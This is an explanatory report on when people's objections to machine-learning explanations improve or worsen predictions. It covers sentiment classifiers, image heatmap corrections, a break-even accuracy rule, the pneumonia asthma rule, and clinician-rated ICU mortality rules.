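# When people's objections to a model's explanations improve its predictions, and when they make them worse

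## What it means to object to a model's explanation, and how to tell whether it helped

Many machine-learning systems give an explanation with each prediction, which may be a set of highlighted words or pixels, a rule, a list of concepts or a passage of written reasoning. People often disagree with these explanations, and researchers have tried to use their objections to improve the models. This work combines two fields that developed mostly separately. Explainable AI aims to make a model's workings visible, and interactive machine learning lets people shape a model through feedback. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, survey more than twenty methods for combining the two. They expect the combination to produce better models, but warn that uninformed feedback can waste people's effort and make a model worse.

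In this report, an objection is any human input that disputes an explanation, such as deleting a word, marking a region of an image, changing a concept or writing an argument. Whether an objection makes the model's predictions more or less accurate depends first on what the person is objecting to.

### A reader objects to the word "problems"

Suppose a classifier labels a product review as positive and highlights the word "problems" as a main reason. A reader objects that problems are bad, so the word shouldn't count in the product's favor.

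Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained simple classifiers on Amazon reviews, using 200,000 reviews for each of five product categories. They found "problems" among the words that pushed a review toward the positive label. Satisfied customers write "no more problems" and "without any problems". The classifiers weigh each word separately, so they give "problems" a positive weight without accounting for the "no more" before it.

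Whether the reader should get their way depends on what lies behind the highlight, because people use "flawed explanation" for three quite different things.

An explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes what the model used to reach its prediction. Many highlighting methods are approximations, and a bad one might highlight "problems" when the label came from "great" and "sturdy". Objecting to "problems" is then misdirected, and deleting the word from the model will barely change the prediction, because the word had little effect on it. Readers can't easily spot this from the highlight. Qu and colleagues recount an experiment in which Schuff and colleagues highlighted words at random, and participants made up reasons why those words mattered. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, raise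 a similar worry about image models in which a separate branch of the network produces the heatmap of important regions. If that branch is only weakly connected to the prediction, there is less reason to read the heatmap as an explanation, and correcting it may improve the heatmaps but leave the predictions much the same.

Alternatively, the explanation may be faithful and the model may have learned a spurious feature, which is one that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. Suppose that most of the training reviews containing "problems" were positive reviews from a single promotion for a stain remover. The word would then predict positive reviews well in the training data but poorly elsewhere. The reader's objection is useful in this case because ordinary knowledge of English supplies information that the training data lacked.

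The actual "problems" case is a third kind, in which the explanation is faithful and the feature is reliable but looks odd. Qu and colleagues excluded words that looked strange because of quirks in the data or overfitting (learning accidents of the training set), and kept words that were also reliable on test reviews. Leaving out any one of the words they then showed people caused a statistically significant drop in the classifier's performance, so a reader who gets such a word removed makes the predictions worse.

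Readers would strike these words out. Qu and colleagues showed them to 300 crowdworkers, in six groups of fifty with different aids. The group with no aids correctly judged whether a word pointed to a positive or negative review only half the time. They both got the direction right and agreed that the system should treat the word as strong evidence in just 25% of trials, about what guessing at random would give. People did significantly better when they could see how often the word occurred in positive and negative reviews, together with example reviews or common phrases. Nobody retrained a classifier on the crowdworkers' answers, so the harm is an inference, though a fairly safe one, from the test in which the researchers left words out.

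### How a person can know that a model is wrong

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal account of why a person's opinion of a model's reason might bear on whether its answer is wrong. It distinguishes the true relation between inputs and labels, the relation the model has learned, and the model's error, which is where the two relations differ. Existing explanation methods use only the learned relation. So once a person has seen the prediction, an explanation derived from the model can't by itself provide any more information about whether the prediction is correct.

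Their example is an alien who knows no human language and is sorting texts by topic. If the model highlights "basketball" and answers "sports", the alien learns that the model connects the two. But "basketball" is only a string of symbols to the alien, so it can't use the highlight to judge whether the text is about sports, and its best policy is to accept every prediction.

An explanation lets a human reader apply prior knowledge, and Chen and colleagues describe two forms of it. The first is about relevance. A person may think, for instance, that race has no place in predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The second is about mechanism, or how a feature should affect the prediction. A person may think that more education should lower the predicted risk of reoffending, so a model that raises the risk because of education has probably gone wrong. The complaint about "problems" is of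 the second kind, because the reader accepts that the word is relevant to a review's tone but thinks the model counts it toward the wrong tone.

Whether an objection helps then depends on whether the intuition behind it matches the model's real errors, and it may not. Chen and colleagues discuss a model for spotting fake hotel reviews that treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of fakery. Most people would object that a city's name is irrelevant, and they would be partly right. The pattern was partly an accident, because crowdworkers had written the fake reviews in that dataset for Chicago hotels. But people who invent a hotel stay are also less likely to mention a particular street or neighborhood, so the lack of such detail is a real sign of invention. The highlighted word alone doesn't show which part of the objection is right. The next section covers a harder case, a hospital model that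 treated asthma as lowering a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people used someone's age and education to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw a prediction from an artificial model and the feature it supposedly relied on. Participants agreed with the model 70.64% of the time when the researchers replaced the feature names with "feature A" and "feature B", which made participants a little like the alien. With the real names, agreement fell to 54.32%.

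Among the 70 participants who believed that education and age both raise income, and that education matters more, agreement was 90.71% when the prediction and the highlight both fitted those beliefs. It fell to 83.57% when the same predictions came with age highlighted instead, and to 25% or less when the prediction itself contradicted their beliefs. Participants therefore objected to the model's reasons, but much more often to its predictions. The researchers constructed the predictions for the experiment and measured agreement, so the results can't show whether the participants who disagreed were right.

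### Where an objection enters

An objection can change predictions at four points, and its reach differs a good deal between them.

An objection can change the model through retraining. Teso and colleagues describe several ways to do this. The user can adjust the model's parameters directly, the developer can add corrected examples to the training data, or training can penalize the model for relying on whatever the person marked as irrelevant. Developers can also impose the correction as a hard constraint. In each case, the objection affects future predictions on cases the objector never saw.

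A person's objection can change an intermediate step in a model's prediction. Some image classifiers first estimate a list of concepts, such as the color of a bird's wing, and then predict the species from that list. A person who sees a wrong concept can correct it, and the model recomputes its answer for that image only.

A person can object in conversation by telling a language model that its reasoning contains a mistake, and the model then generates a new answer. The model's parameters don't change, but the new answer may depend on how insistent the person was as well as on whether they were right.

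Finally, an objection can enter at the decision. In an override, a person replaces the model's prediction with their own and leaves the model unchanged. Teso and colleagues also cover an in-between arrangement, in which a user's rules adjust a finished model's outputs.

The same complaint about the word "problems" can flip the label on one review or change how the model treats every review that contains the word. It also matters whether an experiment uses real people or a simulated user, which is a program that supplies ideal or scripted feedback. A program that always marks the correct region can show how well a method uses good objections, but it gives little evidence of how often real people would raise bad ones.

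### Right answers for wrong reasons

A model's prediction can be right or wrong, and so can its reasons. Gao and colleagues call the table of these four combinations a "Reasonability Matrix", and they filled it in for a model that classified people in photographs as men or women. One annotator reviewed 750 validation photos and drew corrected regions on the 295 where the model's answer was wrong or its heatmap highlighted something irrelevant, such as a bicycle or a horse. The researchers retrained the model with those corrections and compared it with a version retrained on labels alone. Three other people judged the heatmaps on 750 separate test photos by majority vote.

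| | Reason judged right | Reason judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | 306 without corrections, 518 with | 310 without corrections, 104 with |
| Prediction wrong | 33 without corrections, 94 with | 101 without corrections, 34 with |

The corrections moved many photos from the right-hand column to the left, but hardly any from the bottom row to the top. Accuracy rose from 82.13% to 82.93%, a gain of six photos in 750, which was not statistically significant.

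Much of the change was in the top row, where the model was already giving the right answer. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) call a right answer with a wrong reason a "lucky guess" in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*. Objecting to a lucky guess can't raise accuracy on that photo, only on other photos where the same wrong reason would lead to a wrong answer. In the bottom row, the number of wrong answers with acceptable reasons nearly tripled. In these cases the heatmap was now on the person but the model still got the answer wrong, so someone who looks only at the heatmap has nothing left to object to.

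The columns record human judgment too, so they include its mistakes. A reader filling in the same table for product reviews would put the word "problems" under wrong reasons, but Qu and colleagues' results indicate that it belongs under right ones.

### The break-even rule

Better-looking reasons don't guarantee better predictions, so the predictions need to be measured separately. Two quantities are enough to do this. The correction rate, *r*, is the share of wrong predictions that become right after the objection, and the harm rate, *h*, is the share of right predictions that become wrong. Accuracy before anyone objects, as a fraction of all cases, is *a*.

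A share 1 − *a* of the cases starts out wrong, and objections rescue a fraction *r* of those. A share *a* starts out right, and objections spoil a fraction *h* of those. The change in accuracy is therefore

(1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*

Objections raise accuracy only if this is greater than zero. Rearranged, the condition is

*r* / *h* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

In words, the correction rate divided by the harm rate must exceed the ratio of right to wrong predictions.

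If people's objections fix 30% of a model's errors and break 5% of its correct answers, their effect on accuracy depends on how accurate the model already is. With 2,000 predictions from a model that is 80% accurate, they fix 120 of its 400 errors and break 80 of its 1,600 correct answers, so accuracy rises by 2 points. If the model is 95% accurate, they fix 30 of 100 errors and break 95 of 1,900 correct answers, so accuracy falls by 3.25 points. Objections leave accuracy unchanged when the model's accuracy is *r* / (*r* + *h*), where *r* is the share of errors fixed and *h* is the share of correct answers broken. For these two rates, that is about 86%.

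Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same rule for systems in which another language-model call, rather than a person's objection, revises an answer. He points out that the requirement rises steeply with accuracy. The correction rate must be more than 3 times the harm rate at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95%. At 95% accuracy, if the harm rate is above one in nineteen (a little over 5%), even fixing every error would not make up for the correct answers lost.

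The example also assumes that *r* stays the same as the model improves, which is probably optimistic, because the errors left in a very good model may be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared language models revising their own answers. The most accurate model fixed 16.7% of its errors, while two weaker ones fixed 26.8% and 29.1%.

Each rate is the product of two others. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits the rates this way for automated fact-checking, and the same split applies to people. A wrong answer becomes right only if somebody notices the error and the repair works, so noticing 60% of errors and repairing half of those gives the 30% above. A right answer becomes wrong only if somebody raises a false alarm and the resulting change spoils the answer, so false alarms on 10% of correct answers, half of which are then spoiled,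 give the 5%. The same false alarm over "problems" always spoils a correct label if the person overrides it to "negative", but if they only delete the word, the remaining words may still support the correct label.

In the formula, *a* is the model's accuracy on the cases that people actually see, which may be far from its overall accuracy. If a 95% accurate model passes only its doubtful cases to a person, and it is right on 70% of those, the objectors in the example raise accuracy on those cases by 5.5 points. The formula gives equal weight to correcting a wrong answer and changing a right answer to a wrong one, but a hospital might weigh them differently.

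To estimate the two rates, researchers have to record what happened to each case, not just the totals before and after. Reitich reanalyzes a published result in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after revising its own work, and shows that with these totals, GPT-4 could have fixed anywhere from none to all nine of its original errors.

### Cases nobody reviewed

When a person overrides a prediction or argues with a language model, it is fair to score the cases they looked at, because those are the ones that matter. After retraining, though, both *r* and *h* have to come from cases that nobody reviewed, since a high score on the reviewed cases may show only that the model learned the corrections it was given. Retraining may also do harm elsewhere. Deleting the word "problems", for example, could correct the prediction for the angry review in front of the reader ("problems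 since day one") but make the predictions wrong for a dozen contented reviews that the reader never opened.

Where those cases come from also matters. In-distribution accuracy is measured on data like the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy is measured on data from another time, place or source. When an objection leads to the removal of a spurious feature, one can rise while the other falls.

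Sun and colleagues also used a classifier of men and women in photographs. They planted a spurious feature by adding a green star to the corner of a third of the training photos of men. In the validation and test photos they reversed the pattern, so that only the women had stars. The model scored 74% on photos with no stars but 43.8% on the reversed validation photos, where it mislabeled more than three-quarters of the women.

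Suppose an objection made the model ignore stars. In data like the training set, one photo in six has a star, and all of those photos show men. If the model got all of these right and 74% of the rest, it would score about 78%. Without the star it would drop to 74%, a loss of around four points. On the reversed photos, the same change would raise its accuracy from 43.8% toward 74%. These figures are rough, but a researcher who tested only on photos like the training set would see the small loss, miss the large gain and conclude that the objection did damage. Accuracy may have stayed flat in Gao and colleagues' study for a similar reason. Their test photos came from the same collection as their training photos, so bicycles and horses that helped the model guess in training would also have helped it in testing.

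In the experiment, twelve people with experience of building such models marked the regions that the classifier should have used. On 500 separate test photos, the original model scored 47.6%, and the twelve models retrained with the participants' marks averaged 82.95%. A control model retrained without any marks reached 79.0%. All twelve models beat that figure, so the marks did help, but they accounted for about four points of the average 35-point gain. The test photos had the same reversed stars as the photos that the participants had marked, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would do if the stars appeared on men and women alike.

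## Clinicians who disputed a hospital mortality model's rules

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. One system learned if-then rules. To its developers' surprise, one rule predicted that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

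According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an insider's account, the developers asked the project's doctors about the rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals had usually admitted asthmatic patients at once, often directly to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The rule described the records correctly, but a hospital that used it to decide admissions would have withheld the treatment that produced the low death rate.

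*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted features. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) The team still chose logistic regression. They knew ways to remove the pattern linking asthma to lower risk from a neural network, but they couldn't see what other dangerous patterns it had learned. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could fix it by changing one weight.

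Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the same project. It adds up separate contributions from each feature and from a few pairs of features, so people can inspect each one as a graph. Its AUC on held-out patients was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. It had also learned the asthma pattern. The researchers proposed either deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph so that asthma raised the predicted risk.

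### Why the less accurate model can be the right one

Deleting the asthma term would probably lower the model's AUC on held-out records, the usual measure of performance. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of the asthmatic patients in the records died, compared with 11% of the others, and that 20% of the asthmatic patients would have died if doctors had sent them home. With the asthma term, the model predicts a 5% risk for a typical asthmatic patient, which matches the records. Without it, the model predicts about 11%, which is higher than the recorded rate. The AUC falls because the model now ranks asthmatic patients level with others who were more likely to die.

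A hospital deciding whom to admit needs the 20% figure, though, and the edited model's 11% is closer to that than the original's 5%. If the hospital admits everyone with a predicted risk above 8%, the original model sends the typical asthmatic patient home and the edited model doesn't. The edited model's prediction is still too low, which is a reason to redraw the graph instead of deleting it. But the new height has to come from medical knowledge, because the records contain little data on asthmatic patients whom doctors sent home. Caruana and colleagues don't report an AUC for an edited model, so the actual loss in accuracy is unknown.

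Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the original model a good one for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally get, and a model can learn that from the records.

Deleting the asthma term would count as harm by the test that Qu and colleagues applied to the word "problems". That test suited a classifier meant to label more reviews of the same kind, but held-out pneumonia patients are a poor guide to admissions, because doctors had already given them the care that the model was supposed to help allocate. Caruana (2017) points out in *Transparent ML* that collecting the correct data for asthma would be unethical, since it would mean withholding care from people at high risk.

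### Collecting objections rule by rule

In the pneumonia project, somebody had to notice a strange rule and ask a doctor about it. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues made this a routine procedure in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019). They used the records of 24,508 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from 2001 to 2008, taken from the public database MIMIC-II. Their model used 17 variables, such as age, heart rate and blood test results, to predict which patients would die in the hospital.

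They began with RuleFit, a method that trains many small decision trees and turns each path through a tree into a rule. A rule might pick out patients who are over 75, have a systolic blood pressure below 80 and score below 10 on a scale of consciousness. RuleFit then gives each rule a weight and sets most of the weights to zero. Of about 2,000 candidate rules, 126 survived, each using three to five variables. The model's score for a patient is

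*c*₀ + *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + … + *c*₁₂₆*x*₁₂₆

where each *x* is 1 if the patient fits that rule and 0 otherwise, and each *c* is a weight. On held-out patients the model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on patients who died and on patients who survived) of 74.4%, compared with 67.3% for a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

Fifteen clinicians then rated all 126 rules on a website, which took them 41 minutes on average. For each rule, they saw the typical values and ranges for the patients it covered, next to those for all patients. They judged how belonging to that group would affect the risk of death, on a five-point scale from greatly lowering it to greatly raising it. The researchers didn't show them the group's actual death rate, so the clinicians didn't know when they were disagreeing with the model and couldn't adjust their ratings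 toward its answer. The researchers worked out the clinicians' objections afterward.

To do this, the researchers ranked the rules from lowest to highest risk twice, once by the clinicians' average rating and once by the death rate in the records, and subtracted the clinicians' rank from the death-rate rank. If a rule came 20th by death rate and 69th by the clinicians' rating, its gap would be −49, meaning that the clinicians thought the patients it described were in much more danger than the records indicated. The two rankings mostly agreed. When the researchers sorted the rules into five groups by the clinicians' ratings, the average death rate rose from each group to the next.

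A gap doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong, however. The review *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that one patient can trigger several RuleFit rules, some of them conflicting. The clinicians rated the risk to patients in a group, while a rule's weight is what it adds to the score on top of the other rules the patient fits.

Gennatas and colleagues used the gaps to change the model in two ways. In the "hard" version, they sorted the rules into bins by the size of the gap, deleted the bins with the largest gaps and retrained the model on the remaining rules. In the "soft" version, they kept every rule but made it costly for the model to give weight to a disputed one. In its general form, training minimizes

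prediction error + *λ* × the sum over all rules of (|gap| / *s*) × |*c*|

where *s* is the spread of the clinicians' ratings for that rule. A rule pays a larger penalty if the clinicians disagreed with the records but agreed with each other. Setting *λ* to zero ignores the clinicians, and a very large *λ* leaves only the rules on which they matched the records. The version that the researchers tested limited the influence of *s*, so that it could change the effect of a gap by no more than 20%.

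### What the widest gaps exposed

The researchers examined the twelve rules with the widest gaps, six in each direction, and traced some of them to faults in the data.

One rule covered patients with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a person is. Clinicians rated these patients as being in far more danger than the records suggested. The team that maintains the database confirmed that it gave the lowest possible score to patients on a breathing tube, because nobody could assess their responsiveness. The clinicians had judged correctly what a low score means, but many of the scores weren't real measurements. In a later version of the data, the death rate was 28% for patients with low scores and no breathing tube, and 19% for patients with a tube.

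The coma score was the miscoded variable. The hidden confounder was intubation (whether a patient had a breathing tube), which affected both the recorded values and the risk of death but wasn't among the model's 17 variables.

Intubation also explained two rules based on the ratio of the oxygen in a patient's blood to the oxygen in the air they breathe. A high ratio is a good sign, and clinicians rated these patients as fairly safe, but more of them died than the clinicians expected. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. The two rules covered patients with ratios above cutoffs of about 337 and 342, just above the average, so they left out nearly everyone whose value was missing. Most patients with a measured ratio were on a breathing tube. Above the lower cutoff, 13% of patients with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those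 without one. The ratio was largely a stand-in for intubation in the model. The clinicians' ratings weren't the only clue, since Gennatas and colleagues credit Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan with pointing out the problem with filling in the average.

The researchers concluded that the clinicians were wrong on six of the twelve rules. In two, clinicians overestimated the risk for patients in their mid-seventies and older whose other readings were fairly good. In the other four, they underestimated the danger of high blood levels of urea or bilirubin, which can indicate kidney or liver trouble. The remaining three rules combined low coma scores with lower heart rates. The researchers did not explain those gaps, though the miscoded scores may have contributed.

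The evidence that the clinicians were wrong is stronger for the blood tests than for age. Earlier medical studies had linked high urea and bilirubin to death, but the evidence on age comes from the same records that the clinicians were disputing. An asthma rule would have produced the same kind of gap, with clinicians rating a group as higher risk than its death rate suggested, and an analyst who trusted the records would have blamed the clinicians. The size of a gap therefore doesn't show who is right. The hard filter removes rules without determining this, and a strict enough cutoff deletes the sound rules about urea along with the faulty ones about oxygen.

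### Accuracy with and without the disputed rules

Gennatas and colleagues tested the filtered models on three sets of records. The first was the 30% of MIMIC-II patients held out of training. The second covered the same patients as MIMIC-II but came from a later rebuild of the database, which changed the values of many variables. The third contained new patients whom the same hospital treated from 2008 to 2012.

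Deleting disputed rules lowered the AUC on the held-out MIMIC-II patients. On the rebuilt records and the new patients, deleting the most disputed rules raised it, but the model did worse again once only the 53 least disputed rules were left. The researchers plotted these results without giving the individual AUCs, so it is hard to say how much difference a hospital would notice.

Filtering also meant the model needed less training data. When the researchers trained on MIMIC-II and tested on the later database, models with only the less disputed rules stopped improving at about 400 patients, compared with about 800 for models with all the rules. The filtered models were still significantly better with 6,400 training patients. That comparison used ten overlapping samples from one hospital, so it doesn't show that the result would hold at another. The advantage disappeared when the researchers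 trained and tested on the later database.

*Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* (2024) interprets these results as evidence that people can spot machine-made rules that won't generalize. The rebuilt records give some support for this. They covered the same patients and deaths, and only the recorded values had changed, so a rule that depended on a quirk of the old coding could easily fail on them. But the researchers had no separate data for choosing how many rules to delete. They acknowledge that using a validation set resembling the training data would have led them to ignore the clinicians altogether.

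In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (2025), Digitale, Franzon and colleagues repeated the procedure with children on breathing tubes. Their model predicted whether a child would be successfully off the tube 12 hours later. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated its 46 rules. The researchers trained the model at one children's intensive care unit and tested it there and at a second unit in the same academic health system.

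| Model | AUC, same unit | AUC, second unit | Change at second unit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 46 rules | 0.817 | 0.791 | – |
| Soft penalties | 0.812 | 0.796 | 0.005 (−0.002 to 0.011) |
| 1 rule deleted | 0.814 | 0.797 | 0.006 (0.001 to 0.011) |
| 3 rules deleted | 0.814 | 0.799 | 0.007 (0.002 to 0.013) |
| 11 rules deleted | 0.808 | 0.796 | 0.004 (−0.002 to 0.011) |

As in the Boston study, predictions were slightly worse on familiar data and slightly better elsewhere. Digitale and colleagues say the gain is unlikely to matter clinically. They found no major faults in their data.

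Most of the best model's gain came from deleting a single rule. In the training data, no child in that rule's group was successfully off the tube 12 hours later, but clinicians ranked the group among the most promising. The success rate was 20% among the test patients at the same unit and 40% at the second unit, so the clinicians were right to expect a rate above zero. But they may have had a poor reason for expecting it. The children in this group had been on a tube for only 12 hours, and the researchers suspect that clinicians misread this as a sign that they were ready to come off it.

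*Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain, but it is harder to attribute to clinicians. The system warns intensive-care staff that a patient's circulation or breathing is about to fail. Expert review helped to cut its rules from 389 to 180, and the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of events caught, rose from 0.52 to 0.56 on the hospital's own test patients. The stated criterion for deleting a rule was that experts found it implausible and it was in the least accurate third. That can account for at most about 130 of the 209 deleted rules, so the rest must have been removed for other reasons. Experts then rewrote the surviving rules, and a computer search reset their thresholds. On patients from another hospital, the final system scored 0.53, compared with 0.48 for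 a random forest with a tuned threshold, but its median warning came 20 minutes before the event instead of 40.

### What a control condition would need

The Boston study gives better evidence that disagreement can locate faulty data than that clinical judgment improves a model. The database's maintainers confirmed the miscoding, and the death rates with and without a breathing tube fit the researchers' explanation. The filtered model was also more accurate on the later records, and this gain came from the ratings themselves, since the filter deleted rules automatically and didn't depend on anyone repairing the data. But the researchers compared the filtered model only with the full one, and deleting rules can improve predictions on new data even without medical judgment, because a smaller model picks up fewer chance patterns in the training data.

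The researchers could test this by randomly shuffling the clinicians' ratings among the rules many times and repeating the filtering, deleting the same number of rules each time. If the real ratings did no better than the shuffled ones, the gain came from simplifying the model. The researchers would also need to try a filter that uses only data, such as one that deletes rules whose death rates change between the earlier and later years of the training records. A similar check might have caught the most disputed rule in Digitale and colleagues' study without any clinicians, because the rule's success rate had already changed among later patients at the same unit.

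To test whether the clinicians' ratings did more than expose problems in the data, analysts could correct the coma scores, add a variable for intubation and retrain the model with all its rules. If this repaired model did as well as the one without the disputed rules, the ratings would have been useful mainly for pointing analysts to these data problems. If removing disputed rules from the repaired model made it more accurate still, the clinicians' judgment would also have helped.

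Analysts may also find faults without any ratings. Caruana and colleagues noticed an odd shape in their pneumonia model's graph for heart rate and discovered that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, because all normal rates were recorded as zero. A fair comparison would give one group of analysts the most disputed rules and another group the same number of randomly chosen rules, then count the faults each group found in the same amount of time.

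Each of these comparisons needs one outside hospital to choose how many rules to delete and another for the final test. The researchers should also record which patients' predictions changed, because the change in AUC alone isn't enough to apply the break-even rule. Clinicians' training might also matter, which researchers could test by having people without it, like the untrained users in the next section, rate the same rules.

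All of this still wouldn't settle the asthma case, because every comparison scores the model on outcomes under the care patients actually received. Digitale and colleagues have a similar problem, since their model mostly predicts when clinicians choose to remove a tube, and a child who was ready earlier counts as not ready. They suggest making use of the fact that some clinicians remove tubes sooner than others from similar patients. Researchers could study pneumonia the same way, by comparing similar asthmatic patients at hospitals that differ in how readily they admit them.

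## Users who corrected the words a text classifier relied on

In the hospital studies, clinicians rated rules, and researchers then decided what to do with the ones the clinicians disputed. In the experiments below, users changed a text classifier directly by adding, deleting or reweighting the words it relied on. Some of these experiments found clear gains and others found none, even though the corrections look similar. Most of the classifiers count words, and the most complex is a small neural network, so the results are better evidence about people's edits than about current language models.

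### An email program that users could correct

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues describe explanatory debugging, in which a system explains its predictions and the user corrects the system by editing the explanations. They built this into EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email reader and sorts messages into two folders, which were hockey and baseball in their experiment.

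When a user opens a message, a panel shows why the program chose its folder. A word cloud shows the words in the message that affected the prediction, colored by folder and sized by strength of evidence. A bar chart shows how many messages each folder holds, because the classifier is more likely to choose the fuller one. A second panel lists every word the classifier uses, with a pair of bars showing how likely the word is in each folder. Users can drag a bar up or down, delete a word or add a new one. The program immediately marks the predictions that changed, and an undo button reverses any edit.

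The classifier is a naive Bayes model. It scores each folder by multiplying the folder's share of the messages by the probability of each word in the new message, given that folder. It estimates the probability of a word as

(*p* + *F*) / (sum of all *p* + sum of all *F*)

where *F* is how often the word occurs in that folder's training messages and the sums run over all the words the classifier knows. The term *p* is normally 1. It works like an invented occurrence, and it stops a word that has never appeared in a folder from reducing the whole product to zero. EluciDebug lets the user set *p*.

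Suppose the classifier knows ten words, which together occur 40 times in each folder, and "ice" occurs three times in the hockey messages and never in the baseball ones. The probability of "ice" is (1 + 3) / (10 + 40), or 0.08, for hockey and 0.02 for baseball, so one "ice" in a new message multiplies the odds of hockey by four. If the user drags the hockey bar up, raising *p* from 1 to 7, the hockey probability becomes (7 + 3) / (16 + 40), or about 0.18, and each "ice" multiplies the odds by about nine. The program rescales *p* as the user files more messages, so that the correction still has an effect as word counts grow.

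Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and gave them 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. The classifier started with five messages in each folder, and another 1,185 were unsorted. Forty people used the full program. The other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only file messages into folders. On average, the first group added 34.5 words, removed 8.2, adjusted the importance of words 18.3 times and filed 47 messages, while the second group filed 182 messages.

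The full program produced better classifiers, with an average F1 score of 0.85 compared with 0.77. Each action by its users raised F1 by an average of 0.34 percentage points, about twice the 0.16 in the other group. Its users also scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked (15.8 out of 24, against 10.4). Most of that difference came from recognizing that the classifier also used words with no obvious connection to the topic. Few people in either group understood that folder size mattered.

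However, the comparison favored the full program in one respect. EluciDebug started with only ten words to keep the list readable, and people who could only file messages never got more. Kulesza and colleagues later trained a new classifier on all the words in the messages each person had filed, ignoring any edits to the word list. These classifiers scored 0.94 for people who had only filed messages and 0.87 for users of the full program. Half an hour of filing alone had therefore produced enough data for a better classifier than half an hour with the full program, but EluciDebug hadn't made full use of it.

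### Users' words against ideal ones

Some of the same researchers had already measured how far ordinary users' choices of words fall short of the best ones. In *End-User Feature Labeling* (Das, Moore and colleagues, 2013), 43 people with no background in machine learning each read 24 newsgroup messages already sorted into four topics (computers, things for sale, medicine and outer space). They had twelve minutes to highlight any text that would help a computer recognize each topic. They saw no explanation from a model, so they weren't objecting to anything, but their highlights are much like the words that EluciDebug users added.

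For comparison, the researchers simulated a user who picked the words with the highest information gain, a measure of how much a word's presence or absence reveals about the topic. They calculated it from the whole collection, including the test messages, so no real person could have matched the simulated user.

Participants highlighted about eight words or phrases per topic. Their choices had less than half the information gain of the ideal ones (0.035 against 0.078), but were closer in meaning to the topics, according to a database of common-sense associations. The best word for medicine was "writes", which nobody chose. Newsgroup replies often begin with the quoted person's name and "writes", so the word probably separated discussions from advertisements. Like "problems" in the product reviews, it was a good clue that made little sense to a reader, and it would probably be useless on medical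 writing from outside newsgroups.

Whether the participants' words helped depended on how the classifier used them. Every method that learned only from labeled messages did better with the full set of highlights than without them, though by less than with ideal words. The gap reached ten points of F1 in some cases. The best of these methods was a naive Bayes classifier that added invented occurrences of the chosen words, as EluciDebug did.

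Some of the other methods, which also learned from unlabeled messages, did well with the simulated user's ideal words but badly with the participants' words. One used the chosen words to guess the topics of unlabeled messages, and then trained on its own guesses. With ten ideal words per topic it scored 0.809, compared with 0.635 for an ordinary classifier of the same type, but with the participants' words it did worse than the ordinary classifier. Another method, whose only guidance was the chosen words, scored 0.823 with ideal words but came last with the participants' words.

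### Deleting words from a movie-review classifier

In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), Wu, Weld and Heer tested feedback that was closer to a direct objection. Participants saw one word at a time and decided whether a classifier should use it to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones.

Their first experiment examined how people make this decision. One hundred crowdworkers judged 56 words each. For each word, they saw ten short review fragments containing it and two F1 scores, one for the classifier with the word and one without. The scores were fake, so the researchers could make them contradict common sense. For example, the scores for "amazing" were 52 with the word and 94 without it, and those for "life" were 96 with the word and 58 without it. The scores had some influence on the crowdworkers, but the emotional strength of the word had about three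 times as much.

The second experiment used a real classifier and 25 people who had taken machine-learning courses or built models. For each person, the researchers trained a random forest on 400 reviews, using about 6,460 words and short phrases as features. They then showed the person the 56 most informative features one at a time, on the same screen as before but with real scores, which came from a development set of 100 other reviews. If the person judged a feature irrelevant, the program removed it and retrained the classifier before showing the next one. The researchers tested the final classifier on another 2,500 reviews.

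On average, participants removed 28.3 of the 56 words. The scores supported about half of these removals and contradicted the rest. Participants weighed emotional strength and scores in almost the same proportion as the crowdworkers had, so their training made them more consistent with each other but did not change their strategy.

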